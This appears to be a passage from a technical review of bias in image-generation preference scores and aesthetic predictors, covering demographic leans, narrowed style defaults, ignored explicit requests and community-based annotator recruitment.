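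CLIP, the starting point for HPS v2, has part of the bias before any training on annotators' preferences. ImageReward was built on a different network, BLIP, which, like CLIP, had learned from captioned images. Preference training doesn't always have the same effect, since the audit found the strongest shift towards White subjects with HPS v2 and ImageReward, not with PickScore. HPS v2 and ImageReward both used hired annotators, prompts from DiffusionDB and instructions that usually put a clean, realistic picture ahead of a close match to the prompt, and any of these could have contributed to the stronger shift.

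The low ranking of Asian subjects is evidence against the simplest annotator-based explanation, which is that people prefer faces from their own group. The annotators for both scores appear to have worked in China, although nobody has confirmed this. If they had favoured their own group, Asian subjects should have ranked near the top.

Other explanations involving the annotators are still possible. They may have shared a preference for Western-looking faces with the people who made the images they grew up with. They may also have marked down more pictures of Asian people because they were quicker to notice a badly drawn face of a kind they see every day. In that case, the generators' mistakes would be the cause, and the annotators would have reported them accurately.

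### What the comparisons themselves contain

Cai and colleagues examined the annotators' choices used to train HPS v2 and PickScore. They took pairs of pictures in which one showed a man and the other a woman, sorted them by activity, and counted which picture annotators chose more often. Annotators favoured the pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities in the HPS v2 dataset, and the pictures of women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic.

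If a coin flip decided whether each activity leaned towards men or women, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. The lean towards men in the HPS v2 dataset may well be real, but the lean towards women in Pick-a-Pic could easily be chance. Counting activities also ignores how many pairs each one contains.

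Cai and colleagues have weaker evidence on race. They report a preference for White people based on that group's share of each dataset's distribution, which is 43.34% for HPS v2 and 40.08% for Pick-a-Pic. They don't say what share of the pictures annotators chose from showed White people. If that share was also about 43% for HPS v2, annotators choosing at random would have produced the same figure.

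They then tested the finished scores on new pictures of people doing 42 activities. For race, they converted each score's averages for seven ethnic groups into shares that add up to 100%, so equal treatment would give each group 14.3%.

| Score | Men's average minus women's, in standard deviations | Share for White people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | 16.1% |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 10.1% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 12.4% |
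| PickScore | −0.12 | 15.0% |

White people have the lowest share of any group under HPS v2.0, but HPS v2 ranked them highest in the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues. The audit doesn't specify which version of HPS v2 it used, and the two versions have opposite gender leans. However, White people have a lower share under both versions than under CLIP, so the choice of version can't fully explain the disagreement. A score's racial lean evidently depends a good deal on the pictures and prompts in the test.

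*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) makes that more plausible. Xu, who was not part of the ImageReward team, lightened or darkened only the skin in 54 generated faces and 210 photographs of real faces. HPS v2 scored generated faces higher with darker skin but real faces higher with lighter skin. LAION's predictor strongly favoured darker skin on the generated faces and slightly favoured lighter skin in the photographs. On real faces, it mostly gave lower scores for any change from the original, and changing the lightness of the background by the same amount lowered the score about as much. Xu notes that skin lightness is only one part of how people perceive race, so these results neither confirm nor refute the audit's. They do give a reason to repeat the audit's tests on photographs, since its matched pictures are synthetic.

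HPS v2.0 started as CLIP, with almost no gender lean, and ended with a strong lean towards men, in the same direction as the choices in its dataset. The preference data therefore probably caused the change, but the reason may be the pictures in it rather than a preference for men. Some of the HPS v2 candidates are real photographs from COCO. If those photographs more often show men skateboarding, and annotators prefer real photographs to images generated by 2023 models, pictures of men will win many comparisons for reasons unrelated to gender. A researcher could check this easily by removing every pair that contains a photograph and counting the remaining choices.

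Cai and colleagues also showed that preference labels alone can give a reward model a gender lean. They built 2.94 million pairs of pictures, each matching a man with a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. In one copy of the dataset they labelled the man as preferred every time, and in the other the woman. Reward models trained on the two copies had gender leans of +1.53 and −0.74. The pictures and prompts were the same, so the labels caused the difference. But real annotators are never this one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show that labels produced the lean in HPS v2.

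When the researchers used these two reward models to tune a video generator, it still depicted mostly men in both cases. Men made up about 90% of the people it depicted before tuning, 98% after tuning towards men and 65% after tuning towards women.

Tuning the same generator on HPS v2.0 hardly changed its racial mix. Figures from Cai and colleagues imply that the share of White people went from about 89% to 87%, while Black and East Asian people, who had made up 1 to 2% each, disappeared. Cai and colleagues describe a large fall in the over-representation of White people, but their measure appears to depend on the number of ethnic groups shown, which fell from four to two. The near-total shift to White subjects in the noise experiments may therefore not carry over to tuned generators, at least for video.

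### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out whether annotators, pictures or the underlying network cause the bias, researchers would have to vary each one while holding the others fixed. They could recruit pools of annotators in two countries and have both judge the same pairs of pictures under the same instructions, with several people judging each pair and a record of who chose what. Half of the pairs would contain ordinary generator output. In the other half, people of every group would be equally well drawn, with the same lighting, clothes and background. They would then train eight reward models, one for each combination of pool, kind of pair and starting network (CLIP or BLIP), and repeat the training on random halves of each pool to measure chance variation.

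They would also need a version trained on coin-flip labels, to show what training does when the labels reflect no preference. ReNO would then run with each reward model from the same starting noise, with λ set so that each model influences the image equally strongly. People rather than CLIP would judge the subjects' apparent race and gender.

If the annotators' taste matters, reward models trained on different pools should differ more than reward models trained on two halves of the same pool. If badly drawn faces are the cause, the bias should shrink when both images in a pair are equally well drawn, whichever pool judged them. If the network is the cause, the bias should differ between CLIP and BLIP and should remain when the labels are assigned by coin flip.

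Agreement between the two pools would not show that the annotators were unbiased, because people in both countries might share the same prejudice. If both pools kept choosing the White doctor in the equally well-drawn pairs, where the pictures differed only in the doctor's race, the preference would already be in the choices used to train the reward model.

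## What optimising the score does to style and unusual requests

A prompt for a doctor in a hospital also leaves the light, colours and mood open, and optimising against a score can change those. The generator's default output is what it draws when the prompt leaves a feature open. If every "country road" comes out in golden evening light, the default is narrow, but a user who dislikes it can ask for drizzle. A user who asks for a blurred road under a dull sky and gets a sharp, sunny one has a worse problem, because they already asked for what they wanted.

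Optimising the same score can both narrow a model's default style and make it ignore unusual requests, but researchers need a different test for each problem. They can detect a narrow default by checking which images score highest when the prompt specifies no style. To test explicit requests, they have to ask for a trait that usually lowers the score and check whether it appears in the image.

### The art that LAION's predictor favours

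LAION's aesthetic predictor rates pictures without using a prompt, so its ratings directly show a default taste. Taylor and colleagues ran it on two art collections and looked mainly at which pictures scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for choosing high-quality training images.

Only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York scored 6.5 or higher. They include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, the nineteenth-century printmakers known for Japanese landscapes, made 55 of them. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, ancient West Asian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

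Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, Western tastes. Those tastes may not fully explain the result, because none of the museum's 30,011 Greek and Roman images or its medieval images reached 6.5 either. The Greek and Roman median of 4.29 was the lowest of any department. Both departments hold a great deal of sculpture, pottery and metalwork, so the predictor may give lower scores to photographs of objects, wherever the objects come from. Taylor and colleagues accept that a preference for flat, figurative art may explain part of the result. Comparing only paintings, for example Persian miniatures with European portraits of similar size, would help to separate the two explanations.

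The other collection, WikiArt, avoids most of this difficulty because it contains 81,444 pictures of artworks, mainly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s.

| Genre, style or artist | Pictures | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 693 |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 505 |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 646 |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 12 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 |
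| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard were French painters of city streets. The audit's figures imply that they painted about 16% of the WikiArt pictures above the threshold, though their work makes up only 0.5% of the collection.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of aesthetic quality. That description fits the scores of the abstract paintings but not those of some others. Hokusai's prints are flat and stylised, Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median score than Realist ones (5.89 against 5.87), and Dalí painted his melting clocks in careful detail. The predictor seems closer to a measure of how attractively a picture shows a recognisable place or person.

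LAION's founder may have made the taste narrower by using only the average rating for each picture. The researchers who compiled the contest photographs had published the full spread of votes, and they found that the pictures voters disagreed about most tended to be "non-conventional". A photograph that half the voters rate 9 and half rate 2 averages 5.5, the same as one that everybody finds middling, and both would miss the 6.5 threshold.

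The predictor also favours some subjects over others. Taylor and colleagues examined the captions of about 1.2 billion web images that it had rated at least 4.5. Among images rated above 6.5, captions mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims less often. In that group, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay" or "gays", and nine contained "transgender" or its plural. Taylor and colleagues connect the result for women to the male gaze in Western art. But a caption doesn't show how a picture presents someone, and the predictor doesn't simply give high scores to pictures of undressed women, since only three of WikiArt's 1,923 nude paintings reached 6.5.

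Filtering training images with such a predictor can also limit what a generator can draw, depending on the cut-off. The median abstract painting in WikiArt scores 4.94, so a filter set at 4.5 would keep most of them. A filter set at 6.5 would remove them all, and a generator trained only on the remaining images would have little basis for producing one on request. Researchers also use aesthetic predictors as rewards, as in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) still uses LAION's predictor this way.

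### Asking for blur, gloom and clashing colour

Guo, Qian and colleagues tested explicit requests in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025). In 2026 they presented a revised version, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, as a position paper, which argues for a view and also reports experiments.

They took 300 captions from COCO. From the labelling guidelines of another reward model, VisionReward, they took a dozen aspects of a picture, such as clarity, lighting, colour and emotion. For each caption they picked two to four aspects at random, and a language model rewrote the caption to ask for what the guidelines describe as bad, such as blur, gloom or clashing colours. Ten generators each drew one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten one.

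The researchers then used several scores to rate both pictures against the rewritten request. They had already used Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts pictures, to determine which picture fitted the request better, and had removed ties.

| Score or network | Picked the better-fitting picture | Source of its preference data |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | Hired annotators, Midjourney users and older datasets |
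| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% | Hired annotators |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | Hired annotators |
| HPS (the first version) | 83.5% | Discord users |
| PickScore | 85.1% | Users of a web application |
| CLIP | 91.3% | None |
| BLIP | 96.5% | None |

The results for CLIP and BLIP suggest that networks of this kind could handle the requests. But ImageReward did 20 points worse than BLIP, which it started from, and HPS v2.1 did 35 points worse than the CLIP model in this test.

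Annotators were usually told to rank a clean picture above a closer match to the prompt, which could explain much of this. If, in addition, hardly any prompts in the dataset ask for blur, a reward model can learn that blur always lowers the score. Suppose the blurred road gains 0.6 for matching the request and loses 1.4 for being blurred. It then scores 0.8 below the sharp road, and its chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry model is only 31%.

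The two scores that were trained only on users' own choices did better than those that relied on hired annotators. That makes sense, because users who type a strange request and choose the picture that fulfils it train the score to reward such pictures. But the comparison covers only a few scores, which also differ in other ways, and HPSv3 did worst even though its training data includes choices by Midjourney and Pick-a-Pic users. HPSv3 also uses a different underlying network, which the researchers did not test untuned, so they can't say how much of its result comes from preference training.

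### How much the test can show

In almost every pair, the right answer was the picture drawn from the rewritten request. The published results include a measure called F1, which allows a rough estimate of how often:

`F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors)`

CLIP's F1 of 0.954 and error rate of 8.7% imply that it correctly picked the picture drawn from the rewritten request in about 90% of pairs. That picture was therefore the right answer in at least that share of pairs. A program that always picked it, without analysing it, would have done about as well as CLIP, and so would a score that rated ugly pictures higher.

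CLIP's 91.3% is therefore weak evidence that it scores pictures by how well they fit the request. HPSv3's 38.1% is much more informative, because it means HPSv3 usually scored the cleaner picture higher even when the prompt asked for the other one. Guo and colleagues also report AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5 however unbalanced the answers are. BLIP scores 0.888, CLIP 0.810, PickScore 0.713, HPS v2.1 0.534 and HPSv3 0.385. These figures support the main result, although they depend on the small number of pairs where the ordinary picture was the better fit.

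The answer key also comes from a language model, the same one that rewrote the requests. Guo and colleagues defend this by arguing that whether a picture matches a request is a matter of fact, unlike which picture is more beautiful. To check the key, they asked 18 people to judge ten examples each, from a set of 40. The model's answers and the people's average answers had a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement, but the sample was small, and the researchers had removed pictures that might upset people, presumably including some of the gloomiest.

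Another language model, GPT-5-Chat, matched the key on 85.3% of the pairs, with the researchers counting its ties as votes for the ordinary picture. PickScore matched the key almost exactly as often, so it's hard to say that it failed this test. HPS v2.1 and HPSv3 scored too low for possible errors in the key to explain their results.

### What tuned generators do with the requests

A biased score matters to users mainly if the generator tuned on it stops following their requests. DanceFlux is a version of the generator FLUX.1 dev that its developers tuned on HPS v2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten request fitted that request no better than its ordinary picture did, although the judge counted even a slight improvement as a success.

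Guo and colleagues compared DanceFlux and other tuned generators with their base models. They used HPSv3 to score the original picture and the one made from a rewritten request, both against the original caption. Because HPSv3 favours polished pictures, a large drop in score means that the generator produced a less conventionally polished picture when asked to. They used BLIP to measure how well the new picture matched the rewritten request.

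| Generator | Tuned on | Drop in HPSv3 score | Match on BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | Base model | 3.2 | 0.893 |
| DanceFlux | HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 1.1 | 0.813 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 5.2 | 0.938 |
| The same, tuned for instructions | GenEval, a test of following prompts | 4.9 | 0.958 |
| The same, tuned for looks | PickScore | 2.8 | 0.942 |

DanceFlux moved about a third as far from the polished look as its base model did, and its pictures matched the requests less well. It also improved on its ordinary picture significantly less often. Including CLIP in the reward did not prevent this. The comparison may even understate the effect of tuning, since Guo and colleagues think FLUX.1 dev had probably already been through some aesthetic tuning. (FLUX.1 Krea, tuned to one team's taste, did best of the FLUX versions.)

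Tuning on PickScore had a milder effect. The pictures became more polished, but the generator's success rate did not fall significantly and its match on BLIP stayed about the same. Together with PickScore's 85.1% in the earlier test, this suggests that the damage depends on which preferences the score learned.

The requests were a stress test, so the 64% doesn't estimate how often DanceFlux fails in ordinary use. No user wrote them, and a random mixture of faults from a labelling guide may be harder to draw than a photographer's request for a soft, grainy portrait. FLUX.2 has since succeeded the FLUX.1 models, but Ban and colleagues found that it embellished images after they tuned it on a preference score alone, which suggests that the problem may remain.

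### Sad and angry faces

Emotion was one of the aspects in the main experiment, and Guo and colleagues tested it again with more control. They generated happy faces with Nano Banana, Google's closed image generator, and had it edit them into angry, fearful and sad versions while changing as little else as possible. They then computed each score using a prompt that described the negative emotion.

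| Score or network | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPS v2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

The percentages are how often each model scored the face with the requested emotion higher. When the requested emotion was anger, HPSv3 scored the wrong face higher four times out of five.

This design may be flawed because every negative face is an edited picture and every happy face is an original. If editing leaves small faults in the skin or the eyes, they will lower the negative face's score, because the score is trained to penalise faults. Editing original sad faces into happy ones would show how large this effect is.

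In a separate test of generators, Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts, each with a blank that they filled with each of four emotions in turn. They cropped each picture to the face, and BLIP rated how well it showed the emotion. FLUX.1 dev scored about 0.5 for all four. DanceFlux, a tuned version of it, scored 0.61 for happy faces, but only 0.36 for sad ones, 0.33 for fearful ones and 0.27 for angry ones. Tuning seems to have made happy faces easier to get and the other three harder. They note that earlier research found the opposite bias, towards negative emotion, in the generators it tested.

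### Scores for real photographs and paintings

An artist's deliberate blur might deserve a better score than a generator's imitation of it, so Guo and colleagues used language models to find and check 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure or similar choices in the AVA collection of contest photographs. For each photograph, a language model wrote one caption that included the style and another that described only the content. The generator Z-Image Turbo made a clean picture from the content-only caption, and HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the generated picture against the caption that included the style.

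The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average. If we ignore the spread HPSv3 attaches to its scores, a gap of that size means a predicted 99.7% chance that people would prefer the clean picture. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs with analogue degradation.

Some of this gap could come from the photographs' age. They date from 2012 or earlier, and many are probably smaller or more compressed than a newly generated picture. Scoring conventional photographs from the same site in the same way would show how large the gap is without deliberate blur.

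The test on paintings gives more striking results but weaker evidence. About 10,000 real artworks, captioned by a language model, averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would rank them tenth of 12 on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* (1904) scored 1.73 even when the prompt specified Fauvism, the movement it helped to start. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a score of 5.23 for Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. Highly rated generated pictures reach about 15.

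These scores are hard to compare across prompts. The training loss doesn't determine how a score for Matisse's caption should relate to a score for "a dog on a beach", and the leaderboard uses different prompts from the paintings. Paintings also differ from the photographs and generated pictures that make up most of HPSv3's training data, so their low scores might reflect a lack of similar training examples rather than a learned preference against them.

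Guo and colleagues reply that HPSv3 was trained on real images. They also found that BLIP matched the paintings with their captions almost perfectly, scoring 0.996, compared with 0.086 when they shuffled the captions. This shows that the captions were accurate and that BLIP could recognise the paintings, but not that HPSv3 recognised them equally well. The photograph test deals with this objection better because it compares two pictures for the same prompt, and real photographs are familiar to HPSv3.

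*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares preference tuning with the Salon, the official Paris exhibition whose rejected works were shown separately in 1863. It notes that the artistic establishment also rejected Impressionism and Cubism at first. LAION's predictor fits the comparison fairly well, because it gives Impressionism some of its highest scores and Cubism much lower ones. But juries also rejected many pictures that have since been forgotten, so a low score doesn't show that a picture is ahead of its time.

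### The case for a pleasing default

Developers have good reason to make pictures attractive unless the user asks for something else. Most people who type "a dog on a beach" don't want a blurred or gloomy picture. A polished default also saves them from adding phrases such as "trending on artstation". In several experiments, human judges preferred pictures from tuned generators. On this view, Guo and colleagues are asking developers to accommodate technical faults that few people want.

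They answer that low clarity is the only aspect they tested that could count as a technical fault, and photographers often use even that on purpose, to suggest movement or feeling. Emotion, brightness and realism are choices of style. They add, partly on grounds of autonomy, that pleasing the majority doesn't justify overriding what a particular user asked for.

A pleasing default makes sense when the prompt leaves the style open, but it doesn't justify ignoring an explicit request. People who like polished pictures lose nothing when somebody else gets the blurred road they asked for. Nano Banana's results suggest that one generator can make pleasing pictures by default and still follow unusual requests. Its HPSv3 score dropped by 9.4 points on the rewritten requests, the most of any generator in the experiment, and Guo and colleagues also rate its conventional pictures highly. Google hasn't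 published enough about Nano Banana's training to show how it does this.

It can be unclear whether a user is requesting a style or leaving it to the model's default. "An old photograph of my street" might be a request for scratches and faded colour, or only for a street as it looked long ago. A developer has to guess, and a tuned generator will tend to produce the clean picture.

Some systems also rewrite the user's prompt before the generator sees it, which can override a request even if the generator is faithful. *POET* (2025) gives examples in which a rewriter aimed at aesthetics produced pictures that matched the text less well than those from a general rewriter. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, the reward for a rewritten prompt is zero unless CLIP rates the picture as close enough to the original request. Above that threshold, a gain on LAION's predictor raises the reward. This should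 stop the rewriter from replacing a road with a pretty lake. But if the user had asked for a blurred road, a sharp, sunny one could still pass, because the subject is right and there is no separate check for blur. Yes-or-no questions like those Ban and colleagues used could provide that check if one of them covered whether the road is out of focus.

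## Recruiting annotators by group and by community

Most of the scores described so far depend on whoever an annotation company hired or whoever happened to visit a website. Developers could instead decide in advance whose judgements they want. Researchers have tried this with demographic quotas, with neighbourhood organisations in Montreal, and with annotators appointed by disability organisations. Their datasets are much smaller than HPS v2 or Pick-a-Pic and mostly measure harm or faithful representation rather than beauty, but they give some evidence of how much the choice of annotators matters.

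### Equal numbers from 30 groups

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DIVE with a balanced pool of annotators. They divided people into 30 groups by gender (men and women), age (18 to 27, 28 to 43, and 44 or over) and ethnicity (Black, White, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian). They recruited 23 to 25 people for each group through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had 637 left after excluding those who did badly on attention checks. Each person received $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average.

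The 1,000 pictures came from a public challenge in which people tried to make generators produce unsafe images. Rastogi and colleagues chose 450 for possible bias, 300 for sexual content and 250 for violence. Each annotator saw about 50 pictures and gave each two ratings on a five-point scale: how harmful they found it, and how harmful they thought other people would find it. They could also answer "unsure" or explain their rating in a comment. The interface showed only the prompt at first, so annotators could skip a picture they didn't want to see.

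Members of 20 to 30 of the groups judged each picture, whereas a single labeler ranked each set of training pictures in HPS v2. But usually only one person from each group judged a given picture, so the dataset can show how young Latina women's ratings differ from other people's across hundreds of pictures, but not what young Latina women think of any one picture. Each group also has only about 21 members, so two or three unusual people could shift its average.

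### How much the groups differ

The table shows the chance that a random annotator from the first group rates a picture as more harmful than a random annotator from the second group does. A value of 50% would mean no difference (ties presumably count as half).

| Groups compared | Harm to the annotator | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 55% | 52% |
| Black against White annotators | 57% | 53% |
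| Aged 18–27 against aged 44 or over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These differences are statistically significant but small. If you paired Black and White annotators at random, the White annotator would give the higher rating 43% of the time. Agreement across the whole pool was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so most of the disagreement must be between people in the same group. Rastogi and colleagues chose pictures that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so agreement would probably have been higher on ordinary pictures.

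The gaps narrowed when annotators had to guess what others would think. Similarly, if groups have different tastes but similar ideas of what most people like, instructions that ask about both at once, as HPS v2's did, will hide part of the difference in taste.

Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by the agreement between that group and everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Only three groups remained significantly above 1 after a correction for testing many groups: Black annotators as a whole (1.12), Black annotators aged 18 to 27 (1.39) and Black annotators aged 28 to 43 (1.30). For Black annotators aged 44 or over, the ratio was 1.06. East Asian and Latinx annotators in that age band each had a ratio of 0.83, so they agreed more with outsiders than with members of their own group. Rastogi and colleagues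 conclude that narrower groups are more cohesive than broad ones, but their results support this for only some of the groups.

Small average differences can still change decisions about particular pictures. Rastogi and colleagues tested this by simulating a typical safety review, in which a developer averages five ratings and flags any picture above a threshold. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the pictures on which the two panels usually reached different verdicts. Panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian annotators each flagged for bias 24 to 28 pictures that the other panel passed, or about 6% of the bias pictures.

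The researchers also compared their pool with annotators trained in safety policy, who had judged the same pictures earlier. The trained annotators missed much of the bias that the diverse pool reported, but the selection of pictures probably exaggerates this result. Each picture already had six verdicts, one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe and five from the trained annotators. Rastogi and colleagues first took pictures that three of the six had called unsafe, then pictures that only two had. In both cases most of the trained annotators had passed the picture, so if the diverse pool was right, the sample was bound to contain many pictures they had missed. Two automated classifiers, which played no part in the selection, also missed much of the bias, so the selection probably doesn't fully explain the finding.

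### Language models in place of group members

Collecting 20 to 30 judgements per picture is expensive, so Rastogi and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict each group's ratings. They gave a small multimodal model from Google's Gemma family the same instructions as the annotators. In some runs they also told it to answer as a person of a particular gender, age and ethnicity.

They compared the ratings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of picture pairs that the model and the people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. The average tau was 0.02 without the description of a person and 0.23 with it. If we ignore ties, the model and the people agreed on the order of about 51 of every 100 pairs without the description and about 62 with it.

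The large improvement doesn't show that the model used any information about the groups, because tau rose by about the same amount for every gender, age band and ethnicity, ending between 0.21 and 0.26. Perhaps any instruction to answer as a person would have helped as much. Researchers could test this by giving the model the wrong description. They could, for example, ask it to answer as an older White man and compare its ratings with those of young Black women. If tau stayed at 0.23, the model would be predicting how people in general rate harm. Adding example ratings to the instructions made no consistent difference. Rastogi and colleagues note that they tested only a fairly small model, so a larger one may do better.

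### Why harm is different from taste

DIVE measures harm, and its results may not carry over to taste. A developer may have good reason to withhold a picture that one group finds degrading, even if most people don't mind it, but finding the colours of a road dull is not a similar complaint. Balanced recruitment could still show whether groups differ in taste, but someone would have to collect the comparisons.

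Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, came closer to doing so. They recruited 15 to 25 annotators in each of Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, and collected more than 65,000 annotations. The pictures showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were real photographs from the three regions, and others came from two generators that newer models have since replaced.

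In one task, annotators saw a reference picture, a photograph and a generated picture. They chose whether the photograph or the generated picture showed an object more like the one in the reference, and which was more visually appealing. Annotators from different regions agreed less often about appeal than about similarity. They tended to agree about appeal when one picture was much worse, and agreed less when both were high quality. HPS v2's annotators showed a similar pattern, although they probably all lived in one country.

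In the other task, annotators saw a single picture and selected the regions where the object or the background could be from. People who lived in a region often accepted ordinary things as typical of it, such as a plain bag or a car on an unremarkable street. Outsiders more often chose stereotypes, including rural scenes with rudimentary buildings for Africa and Southeast Asia, and meat and potatoes for Europe. In a survey afterwards, one annotator in Europe said they had looked for undeveloped houses and rudimentary tools when deciding whether a background was African.

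This is a good reason to ask people who know a place whether a picture of it is typical. The evidence on appeal is weaker because only one person from each region judged each picture. If an annotator in Africa and one in Europe preferred different pictures of a dog, the cause could be their regions or their individual tastes. To separate the two, researchers would need several people from each region to judge every picture, so that they could compare disagreement within regions with disagreement between them.

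### Residents of Montreal set the criteria

In DIVE and the regional study, researchers decided which questions to ask. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) involved residents earlier. They wanted a generator that could draw proposals for public spaces in Montreal, such as parks, squares and pedestrian streets. They contacted 100 local organisations, and 30 took part over two years. The most active included an LGBTQ+ community centre, a Congolese community centre and several women's groups.

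In six workshops, 28 participants looked at pairs of photographs of existing public spaces and described what they noticed. Their descriptions produced 634 concepts, including lighting, seating and multilingual signs. The researchers and participants merged these into 35 and then into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants also wrote 440 prompts, working in small groups with a computer scientist and an urban architect. A language model generated about 2,900 more from these.

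Stable Diffusion XL then drew up to 20 pictures for each prompt, and a program kept the four that differed most. For each pair, annotators saw three of the six criteria, chosen at random, and for each one moved a slider towards the picture that met it better or left it in the middle. Annotators were told to use their own judgement and experience, and explicitly not to give an objective assessment.

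Eighteen people made the 35,510 comparisons used to train the generator, nearly 2,000 each. HPS v2's pool had about three times as many annotators. By the earlier sampling arithmetic, eighteen people are a very small sample of a city of about two million. Mushkani and colleagues instead recruited for variety of experience, and they released the annotators' self-declared characteristics with the dataset, so other researchers can check whether people with mobility problems made different choices.

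### How the criteria became one label

Direct preference optimisation needs one preferred and one rejected picture in each pair, so Mushkani and colleagues had to combine the answers on the three criteria. They used a majority vote and discarded neutral answers. Suppose an annotator in a wheelchair compares a square that has a step at the entrance with one that has a ramp. They prefer the first for safety and comfort and the second for accessibility. The generator then learns from this pair that the square with the step is better, even though the annotator may not be able to enter it.

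This can happen even though the annotator considered accessibility and the dataset includes their answer. Weighting each criterion or training separate reward models would help, because a developer could then require a minimum level of accessibility before rewarding comfort. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that the majority vote hides conflicts between criteria and suggest weighted objectives for future work.

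The instructions may also have made diversity harder to judge. The project defined diversity partly as the representation of different demographic groups, but the instructions told annotators to judge the space and ignore any people or animals in it. An annotator who followed this rule could not rate a picture higher for showing a varied crowd. That may be one reason neutral answers were especially common for diversity, although they were also common for inclusivity, where the rule is less of a problem.

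### What tuning on the Montreal comparisons changed

The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion XL on the combined labels, and participants compared its images with those from the original model. Of 2,200 judgements, about half (1,100) were neutral, 700 favoured the tuned model and 300 favoured the original, so the tuned model won about 70% of the judgements that expressed a preference. It did best on comfort and invitingness, for which annotators had also given the most definite answers during training.

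The tuned pictures had clearer walkways and more seating, but ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs appeared inconsistently. Mushkani and colleagues also tuned versions on one criterion at a time. In one example, the accessibility version was prompted for a shopping mall with ramps and added more stairs. A plausible cause is that all the candidate pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL. If that generator rarely drew a usable ramp, annotators had few chances to prefer one.

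Most participants preferred the tuned generator at least slightly. The two who did not had both joined after the workshops that set the criteria. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that people who took less part in those discussions may judge the pictures differently. If so, the workshops may have changed what participants wanted, and residents who never attended one could agree with the two who joined late. Two people are too few to settle this, and showing the same pictures to a random sample of Montreal residents would be a much better test.

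### An annotator whom the community appoints

A community can also choose one person to judge on its behalf. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a project with three disability organisations, which represent people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. The researchers wanted to measure how well a picture shows a community as its members wish to appear.

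In earlier work, each organisation had collected 400 real photographs of its community and described each one in writing. A project lead from the organisation ran this process over several months, consulting members. The new project built on these photographs.

1. The researchers drew 100 descriptions at random and added the country and the visual details that the community had tagged as important.
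2. Three generators each drew one picture per description, for about 300 pictures per community.
3. The researchers replaced offensive pictures where they could, such as ones that put a blindfold on a blind person or gave someone with dwarfism pointed ears.
4. The lead rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it represented the community.
5. The researchers trained a small multimodal language model to predict the lead's ratings. They call the result a Community Scorer.

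Taking prompts from the community's photographs avoids much of the problem with DiffusionDB, whose prompts reflect the interests of early AI-art enthusiasts. One description is of a blind shop owner arranging products on her shelves with a sighted assistant, and another is of a schoolgirl of short stature giving a presentation from a stepping stool.

The researchers first asked the leads to compare pictures, but the leads found many of the comparisons difficult. One picture might depict a disabled adult like a child, while another left out the disability. The leads considered both equally poor and could not consistently say which was worse. Rating each picture separately avoids this difficulty because a lead can give both a 1.

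The leads also couldn't reliably separate representation from picture quality, so they gave one overall rating. A low score from a Community Scorer therefore doesn't show whether the problem was a wrongly drawn cane, a patronising pose or a distorted background.

### How well the scorers predict the leads' ratings

To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same leads rated 90 to 120 of the resulting pictures. The table gives Kendall's tau between each method's scores and the lead's ratings.

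| Method | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
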